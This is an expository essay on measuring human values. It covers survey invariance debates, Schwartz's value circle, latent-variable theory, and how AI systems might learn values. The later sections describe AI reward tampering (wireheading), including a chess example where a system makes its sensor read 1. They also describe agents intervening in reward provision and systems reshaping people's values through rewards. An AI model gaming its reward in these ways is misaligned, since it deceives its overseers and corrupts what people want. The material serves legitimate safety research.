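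Sokolov extended the test to ten cultural zones covering the survey's countries and found that even configural invariance failed. The full model did not fit well in any zone. To get a solution, he had to drop the question about men's right to jobs in three Western zones and the one about freedom of speech in five zones. Part of the difficulty is that ordinary factor analysis is not suited to the questions on autonomy and voice, which ask people to pick priorities from a list, so that choosing one item leaves less room for the others. But the equality questions also failed, even though they use ordinary rating scales.

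Only the domain of choice had strong loadings everywhere. Its loadings and intercepts were not exactly equal across zones, but they passed a test of approximate invariance, which allows small differences. In comparisons between countries, most of the exceptions were Muslim-majority, including Pakistan, Algeria and Jordan. In several of them, people's views on homosexuality were less closely related to their views on abortion and divorce than elsewhere. Sokolov thinks the reason is religious law, which forbids homosexuality but permits abortion and divorce in some circumstances.

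He concludes that pro-choice values really exist and that researchers can compare them across countries. The evidence for comparability is good, but three questions are too few to test whether a single variable accounts for the answers. Three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, and a tetrad test needs at least four indicators. Pro-choice values could therefore be a common cause of the three answers, or the answers could influence one another in much the same way in most countries.

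### The defence of the index as a composite

Welzel and the political scientist Ronald Inglehart answer that such tests use the wrong standard. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016), they argue that researchers should judge a measure mainly by its links to other things, such as democracy, rather than by whether its items agree with each other. They say that an index can have strong and important links to other things across countries even when its items fail to converge among individuals.

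Two attitudes can correlate strongly across countries even if they are unrelated among people within each country. Suppose a country's history accounts for 10 per cent of the worldwide variance in support for gender equality and in support for free speech, and affects both in the same way. If the two attitudes are otherwise unrelated, they don't correlate within any country, and they correlate at only 0.10 among all the individuals in the world. But if we interview 1,000 people in each country and compare national averages, the correlation is 0.99, because individual differences nearly cancel out. We could then predict a country's average on one attitude from its average on the other, which makes the two averages nearly redundant, because a common cause affects both attitudes across the whole population.

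Shared bias can have the same effect. If people in some countries are more willing to give liberal answers to an interviewer, all the national averages in those countries rise together. Sokolov showed by simulation that such country-level bias can strengthen correlations between national averages. Strong correlations between national averages are therefore not enough to show that the index measures values.

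Welzel also explains why the items need not agree among individuals. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he says that people can reach similar totals through very different combinations of answers, which he calls "compositional substitutability". For example, one person may support abortion rights and care little about free speech, while another has the opposite views and the same score.

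That is how a composite works, but the total can mislead, as total cholesterol can. Sokolov reports that the index mixes several kinds of values, which differ in how they are associated with political outcomes, including a measure of effective democracy. If so, the total hides differences that matter for its intended purpose. The index could still be useful for prediction if its weights were chosen separately for each outcome.

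Another defence questions the tests themselves. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that much non-invariance arises because scales have a fixed range. Suppose half the people in one country answer yes to each of two questions. The answers can then correlate perfectly. In another country, half say yes to the first question but only 5 per cent say yes to the second. Even if everyone in that 5 per cent also says yes to the first question, the correlation is only 0.23. The loadings will differ between the countries even if people understand the questions the same way.

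A limited range of answers can also make invariance fail, so not every failure should be treated as a difference in understanding. This might help explain the results for homosexuality in some Muslim-majority countries, where acceptance is so low that answers vary little. It is less convincing as an explanation of all of Sokolov's results, because his test of the 12 questions treated nine of them as ordered categories. Such models are designed to allow for uneven answers, although they rely on assumptions about the underlying attitudes. A limited range also does not show that the index is a composite, because it would affect the indicators of a common cause in the same way.

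### The rejoinder

In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) object that Welzel and colleagues assume a formative model of values without arguing for it. Their other main objection is that testing an index by its links to outside variables already assumes that its scores are comparable.

For example, suppose people in ten countries privately hold the same views on homosexuality, but those in the five democracies feel freer to say they accept it. The index will be higher in the democracies and will correlate strongly with democracy. Judged by its correlations with external variables, it will look like an excellent measure of values, although it has measured freedom to speak. Researchers cannot detect this error from the correlation, because the bias produced the correlation.

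A composite has this problem too. An index defined as the average of the recorded answers is correct by definition, but it describes answers and not necessarily values. A composite of attitudes requires each answer to measure its attitude equally well in every country. Sokolov (2021), in *Comparability of Formative Measures*, notes that the simplest formative model assumes no measurement error and gives every indicator the same weight.

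Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, reply with a mathematical proof that differences between group averages on scales with a fixed range produce non-invariance. The proof strengthens their case against mechanical use of the tests, but answering the objection about circular validation would require evidence from outside the survey answers, such as behaviour that people have no reason to conceal.

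The data therefore count against a single reflective variable behind all 12 answers worldwide. They are compatible with a composite, but any other correlations would be too. Welzel defends the index by how well it predicts and explains national outcomes, and Sokolov's evidence about the index's different parts is most damaging to that defence.

### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed a structure of values that neither a single factor nor a single sum can represent. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that guide people's lives across situations and differ in importance. They distinguish ten types, which Schwartz arranges in a circle: universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring types have compatible aims,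 while opposite types tend to conflict. Concern for others lies opposite power and achievement, and openness to change lies opposite security, conformity and tradition. Both oppositions appear in almost all national samples from 37 countries, according to *Cross-Cultural Evidence for the Theory of Basic Values*, a summary of the research by the data company Resonate.

In an idealised version, two numbers describe a person. Let a be how far she puts other people's welfare above her own success, and b how far she prefers the new to the familiar. The priority she gives to a value at angle θ on the circle is then

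a cos θ + b sin θ

plus an error. If the values are evenly spaced, the sum of these priorities is zero for everyone apart from the errors, so a total score reveals nothing about a or b. A single factor fails as well. Take four values a quarter-turn apart, and suppose that opposite values correlate at −0.5 and the others not at all. Pairing the opposites gives a product of 0.25, while the other two pairings give zero, so the tetrads do not vanish.

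Part of the opposition between values comes from how researchers score the answers. They usually subtract a person's average rating from each of her ratings, to show what she values relative to other things. With ten unrelated ratings of equal variance, this subtraction makes every pair correlate at −1/9. But it affects all pairs equally, so it cannot explain why neighbouring values on the circle correlate positively and opposite values correlate negatively.

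The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) treats values as basic orientations that influence attitudes and actions, which is a reflective reading. The circle of values fits a reflective model with two latent variables, each indicated by several types of value. It also fits an account in which trade-offs shape people's priorities. For example, pursuing power often makes it harder to treat everyone as an equal. The redundancy among values would then come partly from conflicts between goals, much as consistent choices let us infer one preference from others.

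## One person's preferences, humanity's values, and what a learner can recover

Schwartz's circle describes how people differ from one another. It does not show whether Mara's priorities change along the same dimensions from year to year, or whether humanity has values in the sense that she does. A variable can be a natural latent over one set of observations and not over another. In Wentworth and Lorell's theory, the observations that two agents share may be only part of what either agent sees.

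Researchers who ask what people want may be studying one person's choices over time, many people's answers at one time, or human conduct as a whole.

### What each set of observations can reveal

Suppose an app records Mara's car-free trips, meatless meals, second-hand purchases and donations every week. We can learn how much she usually does from either half of a year's records, just as we can learn a die's bias from either half of a long series of rolls. Her usual level is then a good candidate for a natural latent.

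We could instead divide each week's record into trips and meals on one side and purchases and donations on the other. Her usual level can't explain why this week differed from last week, so we would need something that changes from week to week and affects both sides, such as how tired she is.

To model a survey of the whole town on a single day, we need a variable on which people differ. To study human conduct as a whole, we might divide humanity at random into two huge groups. From a random sample of 10,000 people in either group, we could estimate, to within about one percentage point, what share of humanity prefers clean rivers to cheap electricity. That share is a fact about people in general, and we could not learn from either sample which of the two Mara prefers.

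### A factor across people and the structure of one person

Researchers usually fit factor models to surveys of many people, then speak as if the factor operated inside each person. Borsboom and colleagues show that this is a large assumption. Suppose people with John's level of intelligence have a 70 per cent chance of answering a certain question correctly. Researchers can't tell from a single test whether John himself would succeed 70 per cent of the time, or whether 70 per cent of people at his level would always succeed and the other 30 per cent never would.

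Psychometricians use the term "local homogeneity" for the assumption that the same model holds within each person as between people. Ellis and Van den Wollenberg showed in 1993 that this assumption does not follow from the other assumptions of a latent variable model. No one can test it directly, because that would mean asking the same person the same question many times and erasing their memory after each answer.

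Height satisfies the assumption that a difference within one person has the same effect as a difference between two people. For example, a person who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a taller person. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for intelligence or most attitudes.

In a good week Mara does more of all four things the app records, so her weekly fluctuations on any two measures correlate at 0.3. Her neighbour Jonas feels he has done his share after doing one of them, so his fluctuations correlate at −0.3. Suppose half the town is like Mara and half like Jonas, whatever their usual level of concern, and that each weekly score is 0.7 times a person's usual level plus a fluctuation.

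If we survey the town in a single week, the fluctuations of people like Mara and people like Jonas cancel out. Any two measures correlate at 0.49 across the town, every tetrad difference is zero, and one factor with loadings of 0.7 reproduces the correlations exactly.

Jonas's own record rules out a single factor. With one factor, the product of the correlations among any three measures can't be negative, because it equals the product of their squared loadings. For Jonas it is −0.027. In weeks when he takes more car-free trips than usual, he tends to donate less, whereas a system that had learned only from the town's survey would expect him to donate more.

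Borsboom and colleagues describe a more general demonstration by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and his collaborators, who simulated populations in which one person followed a one-factor model, another a two-factor model, and so on. When they measured everyone once, a model with one or two factors fitted the data extremely well, even if most individuals had a different structure.

In Mara's town, the factor describes each person's usual level, but elsewhere it may not correspond to anything inside a person. Suppose the schools in one half of a city taught children all four habits and the schools in the other half taught none. Decades later, the habits still correlate across the city and one factor still fits. But each habit persists separately, so a resident who starts eating meat every day keeps donating as before. The factor reflects where people went to school, and no resident has a single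 state that drives all four habits.

Borsboom and colleagues therefore sort psychological constructs by how they relate to individuals:

- A locally homogeneous construct has the same structure within each person as between people. Mood, anxiety and perhaps some attitudes may be like this.
- A locally heterogeneous construct has different structures in different people. For example, distress may vary along one dimension in some people and several in others.
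- A locally irrelevant construct distinguishes between people but explains none of the variation within a person. A perfectly stable trait would be one, because a person's answers would change from one occasion to the next only through error.

They find it embarrassing that psychologists can't say which type most psychological constructs belong to. The general factor of risk preference, for instance, was stable over six months, but that doesn't show whether it accounts for changes in any one person's choices.

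### Whether a cause must act within a person

Borsboom and colleagues conclude that a factor can cause differences between people without being a cause within any of them. In their example, Einstein continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 by noticing that each number is the sum of the previous two. We can explain how he does this by describing his perception, memory and insight, without mentioning intelligence. On their view, intelligence explains why he scores higher than another person but not how he reaches an answer. They also argue that a person's position on a standard factor cannot be a cause because it is constant.

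This last step isn't justified for preferences. Mara may have loved the river all her life and donated every year because of it. Because that love never varied, we can't learn its effect from her record, but she might still have given nothing without it.

In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) responds to an objection by the philosopher Naftali Weinberger. Weinberger uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory that one variable causes another if changing the first from outside would change the second. He argues that a variable with an effect in a population must have an effect in some part of it, and ultimately in at least one person. If smoking causes cancer in a population, there must be people whose risk would change if we made them start or stop smoking. Similarly, if intelligence causes test scores, changing John's intelligence should change his score.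 On this argument, only a locally homogeneous construct can be a cause.

Borsboom replies that smoking is a fact about John alone, whereas his position on a factor is a fact about how he compares with other people. If the factor is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a score of 1 puts John above 84 per cent of the population. We could lower his score to 0 by reducing his intelligence, or by leaving his intelligence unchanged and raising everyone else's by one standard deviation. His test score would fall too, provided we also express it relative to other people's scores.

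He compares this with a race. Vincenzo Nibali won the yellow jersey in the 2014 Tour de France because he finished first. Nibali could have ridden exactly as he did and still not won it if someone else had been faster.

The reply shows that a causal reading confined to differences between people is consistent, but Borsboom himself does not find it desirable or plausible. He says, for example, that this reading makes little sense of research into the effect of antidepressants on depression.

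It makes even less sense for preferences. Suppose everyone in Mara's town except Mara comes to care more about the environment, so that her relative concern falls from 1 to 0. She still sends fifty euros to the same group. Her donation is now smaller relative to her neighbours', but whatever made her send it hasn't changed. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List want to explain why she sent it, so they need a cause that acts within Mara. A survey of her neighbours can suggest what that cause might be, but only evidence about Mara can show that she has it.

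### Whether human values are a natural abstraction

Some AI researchers call a concept a "natural abstraction" if many different minds would form it by studying the same world, as they would form the concept of temperature by studying gases. Wentworth expects the things people value to be natural abstractions, but has said he is agnostic about whether human values themselves are.

He gives part of the reason in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. People care about high-level objects, not quantum fields, which nobody had heard of for most of history. A person's values therefore apply to the objects in her picture of the world, whatever the world is ultimately made of. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) concludes that a system can't faithfully learn human values without also learning the concepts people use to express them.

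In Mara's case, one of the two claims can be true without the other. Any observer of her town would probably form a concept of the river, because they could predict a good deal about the water at one bridge from the water at the last. But they couldn't learn from the river how much she would give up to keep it clean, because that is a fact about her. An observer could have every concept she uses and still not know how she ranks the things those concepts describe.

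Wentworth's more recent writing doesn't go further. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), he says that we don't know what human values are, "or even whether they're A Thing at all". *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, proposes searching an AI system's internal concepts for a good target and then directing the system's planning towards it. It does not claim that human values will be among those concepts. The 2024 essay that compares values to Harry Potter is more definite about when values are real, but its test, how well reward signals compress, applies to one person at a time. Mara's and Jonas's signals could both compress well even if the two people had quite different values.

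One commenter on *The Plan* objects that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the kind of mind a person has, so they might not be natural concepts for an AI system built differently. The commenter adds that how people's values develop as they learn and reflect also depends on how their minds work. An AI system that studied human conduct closely would presumably need some concept of love to predict it. But a concept that predicts current conduct well may not be enough to predict what people would come to value in new circumstances.

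It is also unclear what would count as humanity's values. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth describes a stock market in which traders together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later 150 of each. The exchange rate between the two stocks could then be one for one or two for one, depending on which traders became richer. If the traders who like Apple gained most, Apple will be worth more. No single utility function over the market's total holdings fits both rates, even though nobody can exploit the market through a cycle of trades. A group's preferences may therefore depend on its history in a way that its members' preferences do not.

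Writers on AI disagree about whether to keep "human values" as a single term for several different things. *The Ambiguity of “Human Values” Is a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) defends "values" as a deliberately vague word for whatever an AI system should aim at, so that people can discuss other parts of the problem first. *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* (2025) asks writers to specify whether they mean one person's preferences, preferences that most people share, or preferences that people would have after reflection. Someone choosing a measurement model has to specify which they mean, because each requires different observations.

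### Values of different kinds

Even one person's values may be too varied for a single latent variable to capture. Mara would probably give up a film she wanted to see for a small sum, but she might refuse any sum to break a promise to a dying friend. A learner built on the assumption that she trades everything off in the same way would get one of these choices wrong.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) argues that a utility function leaves out much of what we mean by values because it records only which option a person chooses. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing they would receive the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often pointed to the five treats and so received two. Their choices suggest that they preferred fewer treats, though presumably they did not.

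According to Sotala, wanting and liking depend on different processes in the brain, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. If a drug makes someone stop seeking a food she still enjoys, the drug may have affected the seeking directly, or wanting and liking may be separate variables. Evidence that other interventions reduce enjoyment but not seeking makes it harder to treat both as effects of one state.

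Self-reports show a similar division. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth suggests that we can measure our values by how much yearning we feel when we imagine something. One reader replied that he considers helping sick friends one of his values, but feels mostly annoyed when he imagines delivering their groceries. If one state produced both his considered judgement and his feelings, they should usually agree. Wentworth could say that the judgement reflects what other people have taught the reader to call good. Or feeling and judgement may be evidence of different things, both of which people call values.

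People can also use the same word for different values. The talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* points out that two people who both value freedom may mean entirely different things by it. One may mean low taxes, and the other enough money to leave a bad job. They would give the same answer to a survey question about freedom but vote for opposing parties.

These points count against a model with one variable behind everything a person wants, but they don't rule out reflective models of particular values. A commenter on *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* concludes that researchers should study values cautiously and experimentally, as they would any subject in the softer sciences, rather than look for one true utility function.

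### Learning about a value from its effects

If a value is a common cause of several kinds of evidence, a system that has learned it from one kind should be able to predict another. In the AXRP interview, Wentworth doubts people who say their favourite food is kale salad, because he suspects they are trying to make a good impression. A learner could check what such a person orders when nobody is watching and how much of it she eats. If these agree with each other but not with what she says, the learner has reason to give her statements less weight. If every new kind of evidence suggests a different preference, there may be no single preference to find.

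The reflective model also implies that raising an indicator leaves the value itself unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, describes how this can mislead an AI system that learns by seeking rewards. If a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward in a situation whose true reward is small, a system that seeks only high readings will prefer that situation.

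Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a system that treats reward as evidence instead. Wireheading is their term for tampering with a reward sensor to obtain the maximum reading. In their model, a person has a true utility function, u*, which assigns a value to each state of the world, s. The person responds to the state with an inner reward, u*(s), but the system sees only

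r = dₛ(u*(s))

where dₛ represents any distortion between the person and the system's sensor. If the sensor works, dₛ changes nothing and the observed reward r equals the true value. If the system has fixed the sensor to read 1, then r is 1 whatever the true value is. The system begins with probabilities for the possible utility functions and updates them when it sees a reward.

Learning from rewards in this way does not prevent tampering. Suppose a system playing chess receives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. It can make a move that it estimates has a 60 per cent chance of producing a position that counts as a win, or it can make its sensor read 1, which it estimates would leave only a 10 per cent chance of such a position. If the system expects to treat the reading as accurate, it predicts that after tampering it will receive 1 and conclude that the position is a win. It therefore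 assigns a value of 1 to tampering and 0.6 to the chess move, as a system that maximised only reward would.

Everitt and Hutter solve this by restricting the system's actions. The system may take an action only if, in every state the action might produce, the probability it assigns to seeing each reward equals the probability it assigns to the true utility function giving that reward. The honest move is allowed because both probabilities are 60 per cent for a reward of 1. Tampering is ruled out because the system is certain that it will see a reward of 1 but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the true utility function would give the position a 1.

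They prove that under this restriction the value of an action reduces to

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) P(u) u(s)

where the sum is over all states s and utility functions u. P(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(u) is the system's current probability for u. The observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the system gains nothing by changing the reading.

The agent can still learn from rewards after it acts. Everitt and Hutter compare this with looking in a fridge. Seeing milk there should change what you believe, but deciding to look should not. Tampering with the sensor is like holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes when you open the door.

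The proof covers a system that takes one action and receives one reward. It also assumes that the designers have given the system probabilities for utility functions that match its reward predictions whenever the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter say that how to do this robustly is an open question.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a further difficulty with treating reward as evidence. Suppose we send a system a large reward because it has cleaned the river. It may conclude that the sending of the reward, rather than the clean river, satisfied us. No observation can refute this as long as we send rewards only when we are satisfied with the world, because both explanations then fit equally well. The designers would have to rule out the unwanted explanation by some other means, such as the probabilities the system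 starts with.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that a true utility function exists. If people construct their preferences when asked, they may give the same outcome a high reward after one question and a low reward after another. No function that assigns a single value to the outcome can produce both rewards. The designers could include the wording of the question in the description of the state, but the system would then learn how people respond to questions, which may not be what the designers wanted to know.

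### When rewards also change values

The prediction that raising an indicator leaves the value unchanged applies only to indicators that are effects of the value. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts that summarise situations in which a person has received rewards, and that people come to value these situations for their own sake. For example, if Mara's friends praise her whenever she cycles, she may come to value cycling itself. On this account, past rewards are causal indicators because they help cause values, while the feelings that a concept now evokes are closer to effects.

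Wentworth's views allow for both relations. The Harry Potter essay treats a drug rush as a faulty signal that gives little evidence about a person's values. In the discussion of *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, he says that drugs such as heroin can overwrite a person's values. Both can be true if a single rush is a faulty signal but a long addiction changes what the person finds rewarding for years.

A system that rewards people to get a favourable response may at first only distort its evidence of what they value. If it continues, people may come to value what it has rewarded. Their choices, feelings and reports could then all agree, and the system's estimate could be correct, because the system has changed the values it was supposed to learn. Without a record of what people valued before, agreement between these indicators can't reveal the change.

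### Learning a composite with a part missing

Suppose instead that what Mara values about her town is a composite of four equally important and independent parts: clean rivers, quiet streets, good schools and old buildings. A system measures the first three perfectly but omits the fourth. Its total accounts for 75 per cent of the variance in the true total and correlates with it at 0.87, so in ordinary tests the system would seem to capture her values well.

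The system cannot recover the remaining quarter of the variance from more data on rivers, streets and schools, because those parts carry no information about old buildings. With a reflective value, three indicators with loadings of 0.7 account for almost the same share of the variance, 74 per cent, but adding ten more of the same quality raises it to 93 per cent.

The missing part matters more once the system acts. Suppose the system controls a budget of 100 million euros, and each of the four parts of the composite is worth the square root of the millions spent on it. If the city divides the money equally, each part is worth 5 and the true total is 20. The system measures only three of the parts, for a total of 15, and moves all the money to them. Each is then worth about 5.8, so the measured total rises to 17.3. The true total falls from 20 to 17.3, because the old buildings, which the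 system doesn't measure, receive nothing.

Maximising indicators goes wrong in a different way if the value is reflective. A system that raised Mara's recycling, donations and survey answers by fining and flattering her might not give her anything she wanted. In the composite example, the rivers, streets and schools do improve, and Mara cares about them. She loses because improving them damages something else she values, which the system's model of her values left out.

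Wentworth describes a similar problem in the AXRP interview. Someone asks a powerful AI system how to make a material with unusual properties, and making it turns out to take enormous amounts of energy. The person didn't want the system to cover the earth in solar panels, but didn't think to say so. Wentworth thinks the list of such unstated wishes is endless. If he is right, a learner can't rely on people to name everything they value.

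Designers could tell the system to change as little as possible beyond its task, which would protect some of the parts nobody had mentioned. Wentworth thinks this is relatively tractable but points out that people sometimes want large changes. A system that avoided large impacts would try to make as little of the new material as it could, and might even resist the industries people wanted to build with it.

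Sotala gives an example where knowing the reasons for a preference would help. American law once held that a landowner controlled the air above her land to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. A system that had learned only the old rule would have predicted that landowners would forbid flights, while one that had also learned why people wanted to control their land could have inferred that high-flying aircraft took little from them and made new kinds of travel possible. A composite of past choices does not contain those reasons, even if it fits every choice.
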